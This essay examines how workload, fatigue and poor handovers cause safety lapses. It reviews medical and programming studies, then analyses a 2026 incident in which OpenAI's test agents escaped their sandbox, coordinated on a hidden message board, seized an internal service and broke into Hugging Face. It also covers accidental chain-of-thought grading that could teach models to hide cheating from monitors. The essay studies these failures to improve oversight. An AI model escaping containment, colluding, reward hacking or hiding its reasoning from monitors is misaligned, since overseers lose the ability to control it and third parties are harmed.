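Two larger trials found no such benefit from limiting hours. By then, US rules barred interns from working more than 16 hours at a stretch. AHRQ PSNet's *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (2017) summarises the FIRST trial, which randomly assigned 118 general surgery training programmes to the existing rules or more flexible ones. Deaths and serious complications were no more common under the flexible rules. But Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* that most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, and that the FIRST researchers did not collect data on workload.

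The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–16. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% the year before to 12.5% in the flexible group, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard group. The researchers had planned to call flexible hours "noninferior" if they could rule out a change in mortality more than one percentage point worse than the standard group's. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so flexible hours narrowly met that test. The result is compatible with no extra deaths, or with about nine more for every 1,000 patients.

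The two groups in iCOMPARE also had more similar schedules than their rules suggest. Flexible programmes were allowed, but not required, to use extended shifts, as the reporter Gene Emery noted. According to I.M. Matters' *Flexible duty-hour policies associated with higher dissatisfaction among interns* (2018), an editorial on the trial pointed out that these programmes used the flexibility on only a small minority of rotations. HealthDay (2019) reported that interns slept an average of 6.85 hours a day in flexible programmes and 7.03 in standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes, compared with nearly an hour in the Boston trial. iCOMPARE is therefore useful evidence on whether a regulator should forbid long shifts, but much weaker evidence on whether exhausted doctors make more mistakes.

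The trials also measured different outcomes. Nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors can catch an intern's error before it kills anyone. In Boston, other staff intercepted about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient, so fatigue could raise the error rate without visibly raising deaths. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* warns against treating laboratory performance or potential errors as if they were harm to patients. The laboratory evidence it cites is strong, though. In a meta-analysis of 60 studies, doctors who had been awake for less than 30 hours scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on a wide variety of tests. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would put an average doctor below about 93% of rested colleagues. The effect was larger in people who weren't doctors.

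Smaller trials give mixed results. *Healthy working time arrangements for healthcare personnel and patients*, a literature review, describes a trial in which doctors who cut their week from 56 hours to 48 made significantly fewer errors, though only 19 doctors took part. Another trial assigned 47 doctors to shifts of 12, 16 or 24 hours and found no significant difference in adverse incidents. A second review, *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, describes one randomised trial in which shorter shifts reduced lapses of attention, and others that found no difference in fatigue or sleepiness. Some of these trials included so few doctors that a null result may only mean the effect was too small to detect.

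### Better-rested doctors with more patients

The ROSTERS trial, reported in a 2020 paper by Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, comes closest to separating long hours from heavy workload. It ran in six US children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2017. Each unit spent eight months on its usual schedule, which included shifts of at least 24 hours, and eight months on a schedule with no shift longer than 16 hours. The researchers randomly chose which schedule came first and gave staff four months to settle into each before collecting data. Observers spent more than 72,000 hours following residents.

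The new schedule cut residents' working week from 68.4 hours to 61.9 and, as its designers intended, gave them about four hours more sleep a week. Residents got less than four hours' sleep on 9% of days, compared with 25% on the old schedule. Even so, they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, up from 79.0. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and periods, the error rate was 53% higher on the new schedule.

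Unlike the Boston hospital, these units did not all add enough doctors to cover the hours they had cut. The average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. This heavier workload could hide a benefit from shorter shifts. Suppose doctors with seven patients make 80 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on long shifts and 60 on short ones, while doctors with nine patients make 120 and 90. Short shifts are safer at either workload, but a hospital that moves from long shifts with seven patients to short shifts with nine would see its error rate rise from 80 to 90.

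Landrigan and colleagues therefore estimated how the schedules would compare if residents had the same number of patients on both. The answer depended on how they put workload into the statistical model:

| Treatment of patients per resident | Error rate on the shorter schedule, relative to the longer one |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.53 |
| Adjusted as a continuous number | 0.54 |
| Adjusted using four bands | 0.74 |
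| Adjusted using three bands | 1.32 |

A figure below 1 means the shorter schedule was safer. The first adjustment suggests that this schedule would have cut errors by almost half at equal workload, but the last suggests it would have raised them by about a third. The researchers call the model unstable and the workload findings exploratory.

The instability is unsurprising because the team used only 12 workload values, one average for each hospital on each schedule. Within a hospital, the average changed only when the schedule did. Separating the effects of workload and schedule therefore requires comparing hospitals where workload rose a lot with hospitals where it rose little, and six hospitals are very few for that. The effect of the schedule also seemed to depend on the workload, so no single adjusted figure could describe it properly.

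The randomised comparison supports the conclusion that the new schedule, with the extra patients that came with it, led to more errors on average. The 0.54 does not prove that shorter shifts are safer once workload is equal. Fatigue is an unlikely reason for the increase in errors, since residents slept more and did better on alertness tests. Handovers may be a reason, but they became more frequent at all six hospitals and only three had more errors. There was no difference in errors at two hospitals, and the error rate fell by about three-quarters at the other.

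Workload fits this pattern better. The three hospitals that got worse were those where residents already had the most patients, and the one that improved had the fewest patients per resident. This is what one would expect from Rudolph and Repenning's model of interruptions, in which extra load does the most damage to people already near their limit. But the researchers did not assign workload at random, and the hospitals may also have differed in supervision or handover quality.

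ROSTERS also helps test one of the rival explanations for lapses at AI labs, that busier staff make more mistakes only because they do more work. The trial measured errors per patient-day, a rate that would have stayed the same if each resident had looked after more patients just as carefully. The rate rose, so residents were making more mistakes for the same amount of care.

### Structured handovers

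Studies of handovers test the other half of the argument, that people miss hazards because they don't know what their colleagues know. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on the introduction of a structured handover called I-PASS in nine children's hospital training programmes in the US and Canada. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what to do if things go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. Residents also had a two-hour workshop, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors who watched them.

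The researchers compared the six months before the programme with the same calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and errors that harmed patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about the same time, 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 after, and residents spent no less time with patients. This suggests that better information can reduce errors even when staff have no more time.

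Every hospital adopted the programme, so there was no control group, and something else could have improved at the same time. Reassuringly, harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed. It should also have fallen if patients had become less sick or researchers had stopped looking as hard. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third while medication errors hardly changed, which also makes sense if the programme worked by passing on facts about the patient. Recorded errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to zero, which is harder to believe, and some of that drop may reflect a change in how people recorded errors.

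The benefit also varied between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be due to chance. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17% instead of 23%. All nine hospitals improved their handovers, so better communication did not guarantee fewer errors. Because the hospitals introduced the training, the checklist and the feedback together, it is not known which part mattered most.

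### Sleep loss and programming

Writing software is closer to the work of an AI lab. In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) gave 45 final-year computer science students in Italy a 90-minute programming task at nine in the morning. 23 of the students had agreed to stay up all night, and the other 22 had slept normally. The researchers scored each program with 13 hidden checks of whether it did what the task required. The sleep-deprived group's programs scored about half as well on average.

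Students were supposed to use test-first development, which means writing a failing test before writing the code to pass it. The sleepless students followed this method less closely and had to fix more basic syntax mistakes. For safety work, failing to follow the method may matter as much as the worse code, since many safeguards at a lab depend on staff following a procedure they could skip.

The students chose their own group because the researchers could not ethically force anyone to miss a night's sleep, so the experiment was not randomised. The two groups had similar grades, but those who volunteered to stay awake may have differed in other ways. The team also tested the sleepless group's reactions before and after the night. Eight of the 23 did better on at least one measure after supposedly staying awake, so the researchers ran a second analysis without them. That exclusion rule was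 strict, because reaction times vary from day to day and some of the eight may well have been awake all night.

A whole night without sleep is also an extreme case. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that tracked the sleep of more than 31,000 Microsoft users with wearable devices and measured how fast they used a search engine. One night of less than six hours' sleep slowed reactions by up to 4%. After two such nights in a row, people took up to six days to recover fully. Typing speed is a crude measure of judgement, but this suggests that a few short nights impair people far less than an all-nighter.

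The experiment on Italian students didn't test the effect of time pressure, since everyone had the same 90 minutes. The students also wrote new code, whereas a person approving training environments at a lab has to find faults in someone else's work, which often looks finished. A survey of 311 professional developers, also cited by Fucci and colleagues, is a little closer to everyday practice. Fatigued developers reported trouble concentrating and logical mistakes that led to bugs. But the survey relied on developers' own accounts, and tired reviewers can't easily report faults they didn't notice.

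### Applying these results to AI labs

No frontier lab appears to have published a comparable experiment on its own staff, so any estimate of how much fatigue or workload affects safety at these labs has to rely on evidence from other jobs. Some of that evidence applies to lab work much better than the rest.

Doctors and others think less well after a night without sleep, and the same should be true of AI researchers. The size of the effect at AI labs is much less certain, because residents stay awake when a rota requires it, while someone at a lab who chooses to work 70 hours a week may still sleep every night. On-call staff who have to judge an alert at three in the morning are in a position more like a resident's.

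Hospitals also can't postpone work as easily as labs can. A heavier load quickly leads residents to rush care because they can't put off treating patients, whereas a lab can often delay a review or a training run and may avoid errors by doing so. ROSTERS applies more closely to labs when reviewers have to finish everything before a fixed launch date. It also suggests that a lab could make its reviews worse by cutting working hours without cutting work or hiring people.

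Much of a resident's work is repetitive and has an accepted standard. If a resident orders ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse or a researcher counting errors can see that it is wrong. AI researchers often have no such standard, so their errors are harder to count. A heavy workload could do more harm in AI research than in medicine, because unfamiliar problems need more concentration. Or it could do less harm, because extra time doesn't help with a hazard that nobody knows how to recognise.

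Errors at a lab are also more likely to stay hidden. Even in intensive care, where staff monitor patients constantly, researchers needed observers on the ward day and night to get a good count of errors. A flawed training environment may have no visible effect until the model behaves badly months later. A lab that sees no rise in known errors during a busy period therefore has little reason to conclude that its reviewers are coping.

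The handover results may be the easiest to put into practice. When an environment's owner passes it to a monitoring team, the owner could list its known faults and the reasons to stop a run, and the team could repeat these back. A similar handover in the hospital programme took about two and a half minutes per patient. But a doctor usually knows who will take over a patient and what that person needs to know. At a lab, the person who needs a particular fact may be on a team the environment's owner has never dealt with, and a better form won't help if that person never receives it.

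## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not reach the people deciding

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but different people saw different signs, and those who decided whether to continue testing did not know about all of them.

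The main sources on those decisions are a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and a shorter companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). After the break-in, investigators reconstructed many of the events in both from records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI now dates the first file that an agent left in a shared internal service to 20 April, and the first message asking other agents for help to 12 May, but does not indicate that anyone noticed either at the time. To judge a decision fairly, one has to consider only what staff had seen when they made it.

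### Late May: a sighting during training

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in Artifactory, an internal service from which agents downloaded software packages. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. In many of these training runs, OpenAI had given agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other.

OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether it told anyone or had the authority to stop a run. A busy researcher might reasonably put aside odd behaviour, such as an agent leaving notes, for later. Putting aside unauthorised internet access is harder to excuse, because such access means the containment has failed, whatever the agent was trying to do.

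The agents that drove most of the break-in came from a research model that OpenAI trained while the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI found afterwards that models had sometimes earned reward for using such unintended methods, and that they probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. By July, closing the route was no longer enough, but stopping the training in May might have both closed it and prevented the habit from forming.

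### 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for network services it can connect to. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

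The responders knew about the message board. Another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier, but OpenAI has published nothing that indicates whether the responders had heard about this. Nobody seems to have realised that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. The agents used this access until the service failed on 4 July.

Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The June alert differed from the May sighting because staff investigated it, found the cause and judged it tolerable. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A plausible one is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so the port sweep looked like a false alarm once responders traced it to ExploitGym. If so, they confirmed that the activity came from a legitimate test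 but did not ask whether it had stayed within the test's limits. An extra hour might not have changed their minds, but hearing from a colleague who had seen the internet access in May might have.

It is also unclear who made the decision. On-call staff "advised", so someone else may have been able to overrule them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests people were unsure of this in June.

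OpenAI describes only one decision of this kind, which is not enough to show the gradual change involved in normalisation of deviance.

### 4–7 July: responders repair the service and testing resumes

Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory late on 4 July. During the recovery the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that something had gained administrator control of the service, and they opened a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator access. Their rebuilt version came online about five and a half hours after the time OpenAI's event log gives for the incident. On 6 July they reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

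According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at this point and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the team that saw it in May had known for more than a month. The rebuild cleared the board as a side effect, which may have made people even less likely to ask about it, although responders had preserved the old storage and could have searched it.

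The repair was quick and competent by the usual standards of a security team. The responders worked out how the agents had taken control and closed that route. They did not establish why agents with separate tasks were sharing what they knew about breaking into OpenAI's systems, and the repair did not make the agents less likely to try again. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet by another route, and 16 hours later they had a new message board.

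### 16–20 July: two companies investigate the same break-in

Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company used software to monitor the chain of thought in many of its major training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then, OpenAI's responders had known for 12 days that agents had taken over an internal service, and another team knew that agents had reached the internet in May. In unrelated research on 26 May, agents had created a repository on Hugging Face using login credentials that other people had accidentally made public, though OpenAI may have learned this only afterwards.

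OpenAI's own agents were still not an obvious suspect on 17 July. The staff who rebuilt Artifactory had reason to think they had fixed it, and many others could have attacked Hugging Face. Someone with all the facts would have found the agents' involvement much more plausible. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. If Hugging Face had already found the name by 17 July, OpenAI might have learned whether its agents were responsible by asking one more question.

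At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The five-and-a-half-hour delay may have been due as much to poor tools as to hesitation, since OpenAI was still developing a way to quickly halt a whole class of evaluations when it published its report.

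The responders had no reason at first to link this alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

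### Evidence on workload

OpenAI has not published how many people were on call, how many other alerts they were handling or how long they spent on each. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say whether the responders were overloaded.

The dates of the alerts are weak evidence that fewer staff were available. The alerts came on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July, and 5 July was part of the Independence Day weekend, when a US company might well have fewer people working. But agents also run on weekends, so some alerts will always fall then, and three alerts are a very small sample.

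The responders' actions are some evidence against overload. People with too many alerts often leave some unread or close them without finding the cause. These responders traced a port sweep to a particular evaluation, and the following weekend they investigated an outage, found a hidden takeover and had the service running again within hours. However, overload can also narrow people's attention. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, people under heavy stress fixate on one interpretation of a situation. The response of 5 July would fit that description, but it would fit equally well with a well-rested security engineer seeing a security fault and fixing it.

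Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours. But even a small sample would have revealed that supposedly isolated agents were working together, because more than 50 had joined and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message.

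No person or program was watching for the July message board, so staff were not overloaded with warnings about it; they received none. OpenAI says it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on internal coding than on research work. It doesn't make clear whether it lacked the engineers or computing power to monitor both, or misjudged the danger because it thought the sandbox would hold.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the version it had in early July might have done worse.

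### Knowledge that stayed with separate teams

Thin understanding is the best-documented explanation. One team saw the messages and the internet access, on-call staff later found the message board for themselves, and the leaders of the July response apparently knew about neither discovery. This fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy well, since nobody need have hidden anything. In the companion post, OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

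Missing knowledge does not explain everything, because the on-call staff on 27 June knew about the message board and still advised that the run could continue. Telling the July leaders only about the board might therefore have made no difference. They would also have needed the May team's evidence that agents could reach the internet, or a rule that unauthorised communication between agents was reason to stop a run, regardless of other circumstances.

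OpenAI's account also warrants caution, because a company that has had a serious failure will be more comfortable reporting that its leaders did not know about a hazard than that they knew and carried on. OpenAI says the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders. That could mean the on-call staff never passed on what they had found. It could also mean they wrote it up properly but the leaders had too much else to read, in which case overload would be the cause after all. The incident tickets and internal messages from those eight days would show which, but OpenAI has not published them.

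The gap between 27 June and 5 July resembles a bad hospital handover. The staff on call in June had learned something that the people in charge a week later needed to know, and a short written summary of open concerns about ExploitGym would have taken little effort. The gap between the May team and the responders is harder to close, because researchers who see an agent misbehave during training may not realize that a security team will later need to know about it. In September, OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

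### A threat that nobody had modelled

In the technical report, OpenAI heavily emphasises how new the threat was. It calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It argues that security planning had assumed that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction and is limited by human attackers' attention. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown vulnerabilities in third-party software.

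OpenAI adds that such behaviour does not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team would have seen the takeover of Artifactory as a compromised server, to be repaired and reported to the software's developer. Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would have seen the agent's search for answers it wasn't given as a familiar case of reward hacking. Each group could have handled its part correctly by its own standards without seeing how dangerous the two problems were together.

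The argument works well for May. Few people would have predicted from one agent's request for a missing file that about 700 agents would attack another company two months later. But several of the contributing factors were already known. OpenAI had been studying reward hacking for a decade. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator who had noticed that about a fifth of the test seemed unsolvable could have asked what a very persistent model would do when it got stuck.

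By 7 July the argument is much weaker, because OpenAI staff had by then seen unauthorised internet access, an improvised message board and an administrator-level takeover. They no longer had to imagine that agents could do these things, but they did have to put the three observations together, which depended on different teams telling each other what they had seen. The threat that nobody had modelled in May was still missing from the plans in July largely because these observations had not reached other teams.

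A lab that can't predict a new kind of failure can still learn from the first harmless example of it, provided that the person who sees it knows whom to tell. Better forecasting would be the main remedy, and labs would have to accept some surprises, only if novelty were the whole explanation.

### Warnings that did reach executives

At least one warning does seem to have reached senior executives. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes two employees who emailed senior executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*,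 quotes a passage in which the employees add that the company introduced no further security measures.

The Times saw the emails in which the employees raised their concerns, so there is little doubt that they gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed as a result comes from the employees. If they are right, executives considered a concern about monitoring and put the schedule first, which is evidence about priorities rather than workload or missing knowledge. OpenAI later admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, which suggests the warning was justified, though it isn't clear that the employees had these particular tests in mind.

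The emails help explain why nobody was watching in July, but not why on-call staff let the run continue in June or why the July leaders didn't know about the message board. The release date is also an imperfect explanation, because OpenAI never planned to release the research prototype behind most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

Other current and former employees told Wired in August 2026 that pressure to ship products had crowded out safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and pointed to the breach in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". On that view, the company would have had such failures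 even with more staff and better communication, because it relies on finding problems after they occur.

A longer Chinese summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), includes a comment from Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security. Saxe thinks OpenAI's security is about what one would expect from a research lab that has grown astonishingly fast for four years and cares more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. He is describing the company from outside and doesn't try to separate the effects of fast growth, which could overload staff, from those of competition, which could distort priorities.

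### What outside investigators could examine

The report by Wijk and colleagues is the only detailed independent account of the incident, but it is about the agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

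The investigation covered little of what the people involved did. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, included the on-call decision and the July repair. But almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and their questions were about what the agents did and why. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published and did not check its claims. The investigation therefore neither supports nor contradicts the statement that leaders were unaware of the message board.

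OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also say they wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. OpenAI had other outside help, including from the security company CrowdStrike, which it brought in to validate key findings and suggest changes to its procedures.

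In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. It does not seem to have since published a separate account of the June and July decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September, includes guidelines for investigating incidents in which models misbehave. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. Assessors who can talk to staff would be much better placed to find out what the on-call team knew, if OpenAI lets them look back that far.

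In October OpenAI fired some of the people who knew most about the incident, safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter responding to the company's allegations about them. The missing records may instead become public through state authorities. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Sabin, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

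## Training and release errors reported by the labs

OpenAI has not publicly said how busy its staff were before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has been more open about workload in a less serious case, the vetting of tasks used to train its models. Both companies have also disclosed a training mistake that could make their models harder to monitor.

### Chains of thought that the reward system could read

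In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the code that assigns reward read the model's chain of thought. The error occurred in about 8% of the RL episodes (single attempts at a task) used to train Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

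Anthropic had already made a smaller mistake of this kind. Its *System Card* for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes an error that exposed the chain of thought (CoT) in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, disproportionately late in training. In every affected episode, a simulated user was asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds an older case, Claude Opus 4, and attributes it to Anthropic being unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training.

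Suppose a model can't fix a bug, so it writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code the answer the test expects, and then does so. A scorer given only the finished code may mistakenly give full reward, but one that also reads the chain of thought will find the plan and give a low score. The model can then raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. If it learns the second, a monitor that reads its reasoning will find fewer signs of cheating, even though the model cheats as often as before.

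Anthropic doesn't know whether the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it, but considers some effect plausible. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a hidden harmful task without alerting a monitor, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about zero for previous models to about 3.8%, though this could be because Mythos Preview is more capable. Anthropic also found that the model did just as well on maths problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. This test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

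In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4.6 mentioned its hidden task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. In February Anthropic suggested two possible reasons: the model had trained on reasoning written by older models, and it sometimes did its thinking in its answers. Two months later, the company disclosed that the larger error had also affected Opus 4.6, which is a third possible reason. One Redwood researcher guesses that the lack of a clear division between thinking and answering matters more than the accidents.

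The exposure may also have had no effect on reward where the scorer was a simple program. A program that scores a spreadsheet task mostly has to check whether the spreadsheet is right, and it may never use the chain of thought even if it has access to it. An effect is more likely where the scorer was itself an AI model, and Anthropic acknowledges that preference models, which predict how much people would like a response, saw the reasoning in some cases. A preference model might mark down a response because the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, even if the model's main job was to judge the finished work. The harm from the error therefore depends heavily on how many of the affected episodes used such a model.

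### What a simple check would have found

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Among other checks, Redwood suggests reading 100 randomly chosen examples of exactly what the reward system receives.

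If a fraction *p* of episodes has the fault and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the two errors at Anthropic, this gives:

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Someone reading episodes for an afternoon would almost certainly have found the larger fault, but finding the smaller one would have required a different method. One option is to change the chain of thought, keep the rest of the episode the same, and rerun the scorer. If the score changes by more than the scorer's usual variation, the chain of thought is affecting the score. Software can run this test on many thousands of episodes without anyone reading them.

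This calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. If a reviewer noticed it in only one in ten exposed episodes, the chance of catching the 8% error with 100 checks would fall to about 55%. A reviewer who didn't know that the reward system was supposed to be blind to the reasoning would probably never notice it. Redwood gives the same caveat and suspects that poor communication may have been part of the problem. It adds that a lab may not have a representative sample of environments to check until it has trained its first model on them.

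If the check was this easy, technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the larger error. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that every environment hid the chain of thought. Anthropic later traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the shared software that runs its production environments, and also found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap would produce that sort of mess if staff had put off maintenance to build environments faster, but Anthropic doesn't say that they did.

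Priorities may also have contributed to the errors. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk reports rely little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. For this reason, Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. Still, Anthropic knew about the smaller error by February, when Mythos Preview was in the middle of RL training. Searching for similar errors then might have protected at least part of the run.

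### The same error at OpenAI

OpenAI also accidentally gave some AI graders access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect training on the chain of thought and running it over past training runs. For one affected model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader with this access scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

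OpenAI concluded that mistakenly letting the grader see the reasoning was unlikely to have done much damage, because it had no easily measured effect on rewards and OpenAI's "monitorability" score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. This score measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check that the exposure hadn't affected the score, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

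Redwood mostly agrees. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood's reviewer had felt on learning of the error. But OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect on the grader. A grader that saw the reasoning and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different prompts. If those last two disagree 3% of the time anyway, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

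Even a rare effect could matter if it penalized thoughts that reveal a model's goals. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed trajectories, and a grader that lowers its score only in those cases. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 trajectories per million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so the scenario is somewhat less worrying than the review suggests.) Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning its goal while the monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the error had suppressed such evidence.

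OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had received. Redwood found the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks a habit of admitting to bad motives might disappear faster. Redwood also notes that its conclusions depend on trusting OpenAI, which keeps the scale of its RL training secret for commercial reasons. Those conclusions would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

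How OpenAI found the error is more relevant to workload than the damage estimate. The company used software to search its old training runs for a fault that staff had missed in several models. A good tool can add more checking capacity than a few extra reviewers, but someone first needs the time to build it and has to know what it should look for.

### Environments that arrived faster than Anthropic could vet them

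Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its system for reviewing reinforcement learning (RL) environments was "under strain" by that spring. The company was producing environments at a record pace, and "faster than our systems could vet them". A person had to judge each flagged environment, and the company began to fall behind in filtering and fixing reward hacks and misconfigurations. In response, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and in that time flagged more than a tenth of them for problems.

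A constant error rate can't explain a growing number of unresolved problems. But Anthropic hasn't published how many environments were waiting for review, how many people reviewed them or how long each review took, so outsiders can't tell how far behind the reviews fell.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. Anthropic doesn't attribute these mistakes to the rush, and a reviewer with plenty of time could have made them too.

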